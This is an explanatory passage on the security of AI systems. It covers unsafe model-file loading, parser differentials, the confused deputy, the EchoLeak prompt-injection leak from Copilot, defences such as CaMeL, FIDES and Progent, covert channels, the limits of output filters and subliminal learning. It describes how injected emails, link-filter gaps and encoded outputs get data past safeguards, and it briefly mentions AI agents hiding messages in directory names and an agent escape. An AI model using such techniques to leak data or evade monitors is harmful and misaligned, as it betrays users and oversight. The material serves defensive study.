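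The repair restricted imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. By August, researchers had found that functions inside those modules could also be used to do harm (*Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality*, 2025). In September, another Keras advisory (2025) disclosed that the loader silently ignored safe_mode for files in an older format. Keras fixed both flaws, but in version 3.13.0 a component loaded models in a different, unrestricted format even in safe mode, according to Corgea's *Keras has an untrusted deserialization vulnerability*. PyTorch's restricted loader also had another flaw, which let a file corrupt memory and possibly run code until version 2.10.0, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry for CVE-2026-24747.

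In several of these failures, the developers restricted one format while the loader still accepted a more powerful one. The Keras case also shows that looking like data does little to make a file safe. JSON contains no code, but a loader that turns names in the JSON into running functions gives whoever wrote the file much the same power as pickle would. Digregorio and colleagues, who found several of the Keras flaws, quote Google's security team as saying that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary".

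The 2025 advisories for CVE-2025-32434 and CVE-2025-1550 do not report any attacks on real users. The promise of safety may still have done some harm, because people are less careful with a file they believe to be safe. Digregorio and colleagues asked a small sample of 53 practitioners how comfortable they would be loading a shared Keras model. The average rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe_mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch now words its promise more cautiously. The *Security Policy* in release 2.6.0 calls weights_only loading secure "to our knowledge", describes models as programs, and recommends running untrusted ones in a sandbox.

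### When two parsers disagree

An American date parser reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, while a British one reads it as 3 April. Each is correct by its own rules, but a company that checks a deadline with the British parser and enforces it with the American one will enforce a different date from the one it checked. This is a parser differential, in which two components read the same bytes differently. It is dangerous when one component checks the input and another acts on it, because the second component then acts on a reading that was never checked.

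Skops, a library for sharing simpler machine-learning models, listed the types of object in a file for the user to approve before loading it. Digregorio and colleagues found that the checking code and the loading code relied on different fields, so a user could approve something harmless while the loader used something else. Version 0.12.0 fixed this by requiring the fields to agree.

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes the general case. A sender encodes a message M as E(M), and a receiver decodes it with D. If D(E(M)) ≠ M, the receiver may do something the sender never intended. The paper's main example is the certificates that prove a website's identity. A certificate authority checks that an applicant owns the name on the certificate, and a browser later reads that name. Some browsers stopped reading at a character that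 the authority treated as part of the name, so the owner of an obscure site could get a certificate that those browsers accepted as a well-known payment company's.

Android phones used one program to verify an app's signature and another to install the app. Momot, Bratus and colleagues report in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* that the two programs interpreted the package's contents differently, so an attacker could install something other than what the phone had verified. A package server that interpreted one request in two ways also contributed to the July 2026 escape at OpenAI.

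Adding a separate checker in front of a vulnerable program can introduce a fault if the two interpret the same input differently. Sassaman and colleagues argue that the checker must match the program's interpretation exactly, which can be as hard as making the program safe. A filter for an agent's commands has the same difficulty if it reads each command as text and then passes that text to an operating system with its own parsing rules.

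A checker may also be unable to read a format. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious Skops files to Hugging Face, with its permission. None of the site's scanners supported the format, but two reported "No issue" for both files, and the site labeled the files "Safe".

### Why complex formats are hard to check

Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and others developed a general account of such failures, called language-theoretic security (LangSec). They treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules, and the parser as a machine that has to recognise that language. A good parser accepts every valid string, rejects all others, and always stops. How hard this is depends on the language.

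A machine with a fixed number of states can check the simplest formats, such as postcodes. Formats with nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, also need a stack to track what is still open. In more complex formats, one part can change the meaning or structure of another, and the most complex formats contain a full programming language. For that last group, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an input will do something harmful.

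Complexity also makes parser differentials harder to rule out. For simple nested formats called deterministic context-free, an algorithm can decide whether two grammars accept the same inputs. No algorithm can do this for every pair of general context-free grammars, or for every pair of more powerful ones. Testing can reveal a difference, but it can't show that none remains.

This result concerns arbitrary pairs of grammars, so engineers may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree. Momot and colleagues also acknowledge that real computers have finite memory, which makes many of these questions answerable in principle, though often not in practice. The theory explains why years of testing and repair may fail to make a complex format secure, though it doesn't show that every such format is insecure. The history of Keras safe mode fits that explanation well.

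They advise developers to define valid inputs with an explicit grammar, keep that grammar as simple as possible, and check the whole input before any other code uses it. They use the term "shotgun parsing" for the opposite practice of scattering checks throughout a program, which means the program has already acted on part of the input by the time it finds an error. They also want programs to reject faulty input rather than try to repair it.

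Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 flaws reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. They judged that 35 would not have arisen if its designers had followed this advice, and attributed 13 of the 35 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. Few of the 47 seem to have come from the encryption itself. These are retrospective judgements by advocates of the method, so the true share of preventable flaws may be lower.

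### Which faults simpler designs remove

LangSec's advice is practical, and each part removes a specific class of fault. Checking the whole input first prevents a program from acting on the valid beginning of an invalid file. A single shared parser removes disagreements between the component that checks and the component that acts, as long as the second uses the parsed result and doesn't read the original bytes again. Android's fix eventually took this form. However, a mistake in the shared parser affects both components. Formal proof can reduce that risk for small parsers. For example, a LangSec Workshop paper presents Verbatim, a program that splits text into tokens and has been proved correct against a standard specification.

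Data-only formats prevent files from running code by leaving out any way to express it. The best known for AI models is safetensors, which Hugging Face designed to replace pickle. A safetensors file contains a short JSON header describing arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers. Nothing in the format can name a function or describe an object to build, so the loader has no instructions to carry out. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page also lists a 100 MB limit on the header, which stops a malformed file from exhausting memory while the loader reads it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* includes a 2026 flaw of this kind, in which a Keras file could use up all available memory without running any code.

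The safetensors format does not guarantee that the software loading it is free of bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the library in 2023, and Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. EleutherAI explained in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that the results allowed it, Hugging Face and Stability AI to move toward making safetensors the default. The review took only two weeks' work, according to Trail of Bits. As Anderson's panel argued, a failure to find flaws proves little about a large system, but in two weeks reviewers can check a small format much more thoroughly than a loader that can rebuild arbitrary objects.

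Safetensors gets its safety by storing less, and PyTorch's policy rates it as both the safest option and the most restricted. The file contains the weights but not the code that defines how the model uses them, so the user has to get that code elsewhere. Established libraries include the code for common designs, but for unusual ones it is often in the same online repository as the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) explains that if a user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, the loader runs this code automatically with the user's own privileges. The code can therefore take over the machine even when the weights are in a data-only format.

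Leaving that setting off has not always stopped a repository from running its own code. In July 2026 Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported three flaws that bypassed the check in Diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month. Converting old files to a safe format is also risky, because the converter has to read the unsafe format first. HiddenLayer, a security company, showed in 2024 that an attacker could compromise the service that converted models on Hugging Face to safetensors.

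The safetensors format doesn't ensure that a model will behave well. Someone could train a model to recommend a particular supplier whenever it reads an invoice, and save its weights in a valid safetensors file. Loading the file would run no hidden code, and the model could then produce payment records that fit their schema but name the wrong payee.

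## Access controls and policies enforced outside the model

A schema can ensure that a payment record names a valid payee, but not that anyone wanted the payment. Developers therefore also rely on access control, the rules that determine which users and programs may perform which operations on which files, accounts or devices. The table that Anderson's reference monitor checks is one form of access control. Even when software applies these rules correctly, they can fail if a program uses the same permissions to carry out requests from several people.

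### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

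Every check worked, since the compiler did have write permission and users were allowed to choose an output file. But the compiler had been given that permission to record its own statistics, and used it for a user who lacked it. The operating system didn't record whose request the compiler was carrying out.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Users would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and nobody outside the company would have had one for the billing records. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. They also related the absence of confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence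 a trusted action.

An assistant that reads incoming email with its user's permissions is a deputy of this kind. Suppose an accountant asks for a summary of the week's messages, and a stranger has sent one asking for the salary figures. The assistant is allowed to read the inbox, open the salary file and send email, because the accountant is. Each action is authorised, but the accountant never wanted the assistant to combine them and send the figures to a stranger. The compiler could have recorded which file name came from the user, but the software around a language model cannot determine which sentence led to a tool call.

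### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material from their mailboxes, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak that material. The employee only had to ask a question for which Copilot retrieved the email, without clicking on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it was assigned the identifier CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

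Only employees could use Copilot, so outsiders couldn't type requests to it, but they could send emails that Copilot would read. Microsoft had foreseen this and placed a classifier in front of the model to block injected instructions. The classifier missed the researchers' email, which read like ordinary instructions to the employee. Ravia adds that good training data for such classifiers is scarce.

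Two more protections were supposed to keep data from leaving if an injection got through. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, because the address in a link can carry data to whoever runs the site. But the formatting language allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter recognised fewer of them than the program that displayed the answer, a mismatch known as a parser differential. The other protection was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images, which was meant to stop it from contacting an unknown server. But one approved Microsoft service would fetch material from other addresses on request, so the data still got out even though the browser contacted only an approved domain.

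Copilot also normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the email could induce it to leave the citation out.

Stacking such layers gives less protection than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because the researchers could study each filter separately, find something it missed, and combine the results. Four filters that each missed one attack in ten would let through only one in 10,000 if their misses were independent and random.

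None of the layers addressed authority either. Ravia calls the underlying fault "LLM Scope Violation", in which an instruction from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the model to a program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it, which amounts to a confused deputy.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and that customers had to do nothing. According to SC Media, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. These options restore a boundary between outside text and internal data, but they may cause Copilot to ignore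 messages that matter.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a Copilot leak of this kind by comparing the real agent with a reference agent that only carries out the intended plan. When the email stays the same but the private data changes, the reference agent still requests the same image, while the real agent requests a different one. Secrecy therefore fails with or without the list of approved domains. Microsoft (2025) lists deterministic blocking of "known data exfiltration methods" among its current defences, but by definition this does not cover new methods. In a 2026 advisory, Microsoft disclosed another command-injection flaw, CVE-2026-42824, which it had already fixed and which could have let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Copilot.

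### A label that did not keep Copilot out

EchoLeak got around access rules that were working as written, but early in 2026 a rule in the same product failed. Companies can attach confidentiality labels to emails and set a policy that stops Copilot Chat from processing anything with certain labels. On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot was summarising labelled emails anyway. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes an advisory of 3 February in which Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

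Microsoft has deployed a fix. Other folders seem to have been unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include the incoming emails they reply to.

According to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), Microsoft emphasised that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That may well be true, since employees could always read their own sent mail. But the label was meant to keep the assistant from reading it, and once text is in the assistant's context, an attacker may be able to reach it through an injected instruction.

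Anderson's panel required that the system always invoke the checking mechanism, but here the system did not invoke it for two folders. An administrator who tested the policy on an inbox message would have seen it work.

### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading anything untrusted

Better filters would not stop an agent from being a confused deputy. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent in two, so that the model that chooses actions never reads untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, develops this idea into a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the original system works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a photo of a leaking pipe to the plumber who emailed on Monday.

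1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the email, extracts the plumber's address, fetches the photo and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, so nothing in the email can give the planning model orders.
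4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

The email cannot add a step to the plan, but it can supply a false address, so separating the two models is not enough. A policy could use the records to catch this, for instance by refusing to send a private photo to an address taken from a stranger's email unless the user confirms it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they describe data, while Hardy's capabilities conferred a right.

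The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which some of the material contains injected instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with no successful injections within its threat model, while an undefended agent solved 84%. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

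CaMeL's threat model excludes attacks that change only text, such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary. Its designers also demonstrated two side channels in the system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even restricted Python has features, such as control flow that depends on exceptions, that make plans hard to analyse in advance and so weaken guarantees about where information flows.

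### FIDES labels the data

A plan written in advance suits tasks whose steps the user's request determines. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, wanted an agent that could also choose its next step as it went along. Their system, FIDES, gives each piece of data a label with two parts: whether its source is trusted, and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data x and y, the result is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are

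readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

Ordinary software then checks each tool call against two main policies. A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if it depends entirely on trusted data. A call that sends information may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that information.

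If applied strictly, these rules would soon leave an agent unable to act, because one untrusted email in the planning model's context makes everything the model outputs afterwards untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email's text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to a tool without reading the text.

Sometimes the next step depends on what the email says. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request, the planner can have a quarantined model check whether the email contains one and return only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar. The sender then influences the plan by only one bit, which a policy can reasonably accept. Costa and colleagues left this restriction on answers out of the version they tested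 because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

With GPT-4o as the model, an ordinary agent without policy checks carried out 152 injected tasks, and FIDES without its checks carried out 21. With the same checks, neither agent carried out any. The checks provided the security, and hiding the text in variables recovered some of the usefulness lost by adding them. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

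| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES would more likely compare it with an unprotected agent. With GPT-4o, average task completion across the four environments falls from about 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. Some of that loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

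The finding that no attacks succeeded also depended on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but no company can label its data this way because it has no list of future attacks.

FIDES restricts direct flows of data but does not prevent an observer from learning something from timing or from which tools the agent calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states that such designs assume the user, the planning model and the tools' code are all trusted. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that it was releasing FIDES, previously a research prototype, as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Narisetty and colleagues warn that if a label is forgotten, the deployed form treats the data as trusted. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended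 the opposite default, which is to refuse access unless a rule grants it.

### Progent checks each tool call

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule specifies a tool and conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

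Nobody could write such rules by hand for every possible request, so a language model drafts them. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user on Slack, so the model proposes letting the agent read email and post to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

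An attacker's email could influence these proposals too, so a solver, a program that decides logical formulas, compares each new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If a new policy allows no calls that the current one forbids, Progent applies it immediately. Otherwise the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning the set of allowed calls cannot grow without approval.

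With GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests Progent approved every policy expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. This makes the low rates more impressive in one way, but it also removes the guarantee, because the policy can grow without limit. The 1.0% therefore mostly reflects how well GPT-4o writes policies, which is behavioural assurance by the definitions used here.

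Keeping the first policy fixed gave a rate of 2.5%, and manually reviewing the first policy and every expansion gave 0%. But the 0% result depends on a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never approve a malicious address. A busy employee is not much like that reviewer, or like a user who approves everything.

Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as tricking an agent into preferring one legitimate product over another. It also does not cover attacks that change only the agent's text. Developers can run Progent as a separate proxy without changing the agent's code, but then it cannot check built-in tools whose calls bypass the proxy.

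### The June 2026 reproduction

Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on the model that writes Progent's policies, and success rates rose only marginally. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe ran a similar test with a much weaker model, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with every injected task. They left out the travel environment, where the model got stuck in very long loops.

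They ran the whole study three times. One set of runs used AgentDojo's standard attack, and another used an adaptive template that presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get the policy writer to permit it. The table gives the attacks' average success rates.

| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
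| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced successful attacks about sixfold, and the adaptive template did no better than the standard attack overall. But under the standard attack, the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. The share didn't change in banking, but it fell from 47.5% to 20.8% on Slack and from 56.3% to 28.5% in office work. The protected agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

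Narisetty and colleagues say their result is consistent with external enforcement being harder to defeat, but does not establish it. They tested one defence with one weak model and one hand-written template. The template disguised the malicious action as routine, which may have made the instruction less forceful and the agent less likely to follow it. A low success rate could then reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They did not try an automated search that uses the model's internals, or an attack that uses only tools the policy allows.

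The attacks on office work failed even without Progent, so the zeros there don't measure Progent's effect. In one case, the small model read the injected text in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question. Excluding office work, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

The small variation between runs is limited evidence too, because all three used the same tasks and settings. In banking, the rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7%, which is still low, but the rise may be more than noise. Narisetty and colleagues describe it as within one standard deviation, but at 1.8 points it is larger than both standard deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3). LaunchSafe builds its products on external enforcement, so it had a commercial interest in a favourable result, and its researchers deserve more credit for their caution.

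### Who writes the policy, and who approves the exceptions

There is a good argument, independent of these benchmark scores, that external enforcement is a different class of defence. Adaptive attacks have beaten most defences trained into the model, because an attacker who persuades the model has won. With a rule checker outside the model, that attacker has only obtained a request that the checker will refuse. A fixed policy also refuses a forbidden call however many times the attacker tries, whereas repeated attempts to persuade a model are more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

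This argument establishes that no call outside the policy will go through, whatever the model outputs. But the user wants no harmful call to go through, and the argument establishes that only if the policy is right. In one AgentDojo task, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. The user did ask the agent to pay a bill, so a rule that simply allows payments lets both payments through. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* includes a limit on the number of calls among its possible defences, which would help here, but only if whoever writes the policy thinks to include it.

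A policy can also permit a bad decision that involves no attack. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that had to change a user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. Its planning model could not see the transaction descriptions, which were hidden in variables because they were untrusted. It classified a large payment as suspicious based on the amount alone and changed the password, which the policy allowed.

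Labels can also be wrong from the start. Most of these designs label whatever the user types as trusted, including hostile text that someone has persuaded the user to paste in. Narisetty and colleagues think the assignment of these first labels is the part of the trusted base where deployments will fail, and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed.

When a rule blocks something the user needs, the system usually asks the user for approval. Microsoft calls this the "last line of defense" in its guidance, but Costa and colleagues list confirmation fatigue and social engineering among its weaknesses. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval. At that rate, an employee whose agents made 200 updates a day would get 12 requests a day, or about 250 a month. If one of those came from an attacker, it would arrive after the employee had spent weeks approving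 legitimate requests.

Approving one exact payment, with its amount and recipient, is safer than approving whatever payment the agent makes next. The agent must also be unable to change the settings that require approval. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* makes this a condition of its guarantee for an agent that runs commands, much as Anderson's panel required the checker to be tamper-proof.

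The objection about policies and approvals is therefore correct, but external enforcement still differs from training because people can read and correct a bad rule, and even a deceived model can do only what the rules allow. How much protection this gives depends on the task. An agent that summarises email and cannot send anything needs few rules and no approvals. An agent told to read incoming requests and act on them has to let strangers influence what it does. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem in the field is the lack of a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

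## Information that passes through permitted channels

Access rules determine which files a program may open and whom it may contact, but not what it puts into the messages it may send. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. A tax program, for example, has to read the customer's income. The confinement problem is how to let the program do its work without letting it leak the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that wrong results at least give the customer evidence of a fault, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

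The operating system can easily stop the program from writing to a file that its owner can read, or from sending the owner a message. But the owner has to receive a bill, and the program could encode part of the income in the amount, for example by charging 10.37 euros instead of 10.36. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The program could also send a message by switching between heavy computing and waiting, which another program on the same machine could detect from changes in its own speed.

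Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because it is meant to inform the owner. The machine's speed is a covert channel, which means that it carries information though nobody designed it to. The term now also covers storage that a program uses in an unintended way, as in 2026, when AI agents left messages in directory names.

Total isolation would prevent every leak, but Lampson called it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. A milder rule, masking, lets the customer determine everything that enters these channels. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system would slow the program down or add pointless disk activity to hide its real pattern of work. Because this can be inefficient, Lampson suggested that customers who can tolerate a small leak limit how much each channel can carry. According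 to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing the covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined exactly what it means for nothing to leak. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let s stand for the secret inputs, p for the public inputs, and O(s, p) for everything an outsider observes. The system satisfies noninterference if

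O(s, p) = O(s′, p) for all s, s′ and p

Changing the secret inputs must not change what the outsider observes. Goguen and Meseguer's own formula requires the second group's outputs to stay the same when the first group's commands are deleted from the record, which is equivalent in their model. SRI, where they worked, credits the theory with giving military policies on classified information a formal basis.

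This definition covers every route that affects O, so nobody has to list the channels. But someone still has to decide what O includes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that O contained everything the system outputs to its users, and did not try to describe what users might learn in other ways. If O leaves out response times, a proof of noninterference doesn't cover them.

Useful systems almost never satisfy the condition. A login page that rejects the password "tiger7" reveals that the real password is something else. An assistant that declines a meeting reveals that its owner is busy, and one that reports a firm's average salary gives a different figure if any salary changes. In each case the outsider learns something because the system is working as intended. Designers therefore permit exceptions, but permitted disclosures can reveal more together than they do separately. Suppose ten employees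 earn an average of 50,000 euros, and the average rises to 51,000 when one person joins. Anyone who sees both figures can calculate that the newcomer earns 61,000. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left such inferences from authorised information outside their theory.

The formula can also describe influence. If s is the text of a stranger's email and O is the list of actions an agent takes, noninterference means no email can change what the agent does. An agent that answers its owner's mail can't satisfy that condition, so designs such as CaMeL and FIDES also need exceptions for some uses of untrusted text.

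### Eight labels and three hundred bits

One way to control an exception is to limit its size, as Lampson suggested for the bill. Suppose an agent handles a company's incoming mail, and a separate model reads each message and returns one of eight labels: order, invoice, complaint, meeting request, job application, newsletter, spam or other. Ordinary software rejects any other output. The most that can pass from one message to the rest of the system is

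log₂(8) = 3 bits

With eight possible labels per message, 100 messages allow 8¹⁰⁰ = 2³⁰⁰ sequences of labels, so at most 300 bits can pass. This limit is a structural guarantee because it holds even if an attacker writes all the messages and fully controls the model that reads them. But it assumes that only the label gets out. If the rest of the system can also tell whether the model answered quickly or slowly, each message has 16 possible outcomes, and the limit rises to 400 bits.

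The significance of a 300-bit leak depends on the secret. If the reader had access to confidential data and an outsider could see the labels, a 128-bit encryption key could leak in 43 messages. Leaking a 20,000-character contract, at eight bits per character, would take more than 50,000 messages.

For an agent that acts on its mail, however, the number of bits is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose the company replaces the eight labels with a yes-or-no question about whether the message confirms that a 40,000-euro payment should go ahead. The limit falls from three bits to one, but a single false yes now sends the money. The harm depends on the worst outcome an attacker can choose, while the bit count measures only how many outcomes there are to choose from. In the FIDES example of a meeting request, one bit was acceptable because the worst outcome was an unwanted calendar entry.

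The designer should therefore ask what would happen if an attacker chose each label, which is practical with only eight. The company can tolerate errors if the worst result is a newsletter in the wrong folder, but if a label releases money, the software should require evidence from outside the email, such as a matching purchase order. The designer should check the effect of repetition separately, because one false complaint may waste a clerk's time, while a thousand could bury the real ones.

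### Why filters on wording cannot guarantee limits on meaning

Most agents produce free text, for which nobody can check every possible output in advance. Developers often pass this text through a filter, usually another language model, that blocks forbidden content. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no such filter can work perfectly. They distinguish syntactic rules, such as a ban on listed words, from semantic rules, which concern what a text means or what a program does. Their main argument about semantic rules comes from the theory of computation:

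1. A model's inputs and outputs can include programs, written in languages that can express any computation.
2. The filter has to judge each program by what it does, however someone has written it.
3. The rule permits some behaviours and forbids others.
4. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can apply such a rule correctly to every program.
5. So no filter can correctly sort every program into permitted and forbidden.

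The argument is valid, but Rice's theorem doesn't settle how useful a cautious filter can be. A filter could approve only programs that it can prove harmless and refuse all the others. It would never let a forbidden program through, and the theorem implies only that it would refuse some harmless ones too. A filter that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless, and the usefulness of less extreme filters depends on the task. Like the LangSec results, the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but Glukhov and colleagues cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is hard in practice.

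The paper's other impossibility argument covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can follow instructions to rewrite its answer in any reversible code, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in coded form if the recipient can decode it. The filter checks only the output, with no information about which codes the recipient can decode. Any text could then be a forbidden text in code, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything. The paper acknowledged that models of the time made mistakes in such rewriting, but predicted that tools for running code would remove this obstacle.

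A strict limit on the number of bits a model can send restricts what it can convey in a way that a filter on wording cannot. The word "yes" could stand for a long forbidden document, but only if the recipient's code book already contains that document, in which case the recipient learns very little from the message. To convey a document the recipient lacks, the model has to send enough bits to specify it.

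The limit has to cover the whole series of messages, though. Glukhov and colleagues show that if a filter permits even two different answers, a user who can keep asking could in principle recover a forbidden text one bit at a time. A user can also combine harmless answers from separate conversations into something forbidden, and a filter that examines each answer alone cannot detect this. Both results concern filters on outputs. The argument about codes would not apply to a filter that also examined the user's requests, but the undecidability argument and the problem of harmless pieces still would.

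The paper suggests using a small set of approved templates, such as a sentence announcing that someone has requested a meeting, with slots for the name and date. The model chooses a template, and the contents of the slots stay in separate storage. A designer can check every template in advance, as with the eight labels. However, the system refuses many safe sentences because nobody wrote templates for them.

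### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Developers often train one model on another's output. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the second model can pick up the first model's preferences this way, even when a filter allows only numbers through. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. A numbers-only filter is much stricter than one that screens for forbidden topics, so developers might expect it to keep those preferences out.

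*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, in which a "teacher" model has a standing instruction such as "You love owls". Researchers show it a few three-digit numbers and ask it to continue the sequence with up to ten more. A filter discards any reply that contains anything else. The "student" starts from the same base model but never sees the instruction. Researchers fine-tune it on the remaining sequences, then ask for its favourite animal in 50 different phrasings. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher told to love cats, one student in the paper named the cat 87% of the time.

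van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the original finding with animals and then tried politicians. They trained one student on numbers from a teacher primed with a preference for Donald Trump, and it named Trump in about 78% of its answers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, did so in 0.06%. Both were versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. For a few animals it even ran the other way, so that Qwen students named the teacher's favourite less often than the controls did.

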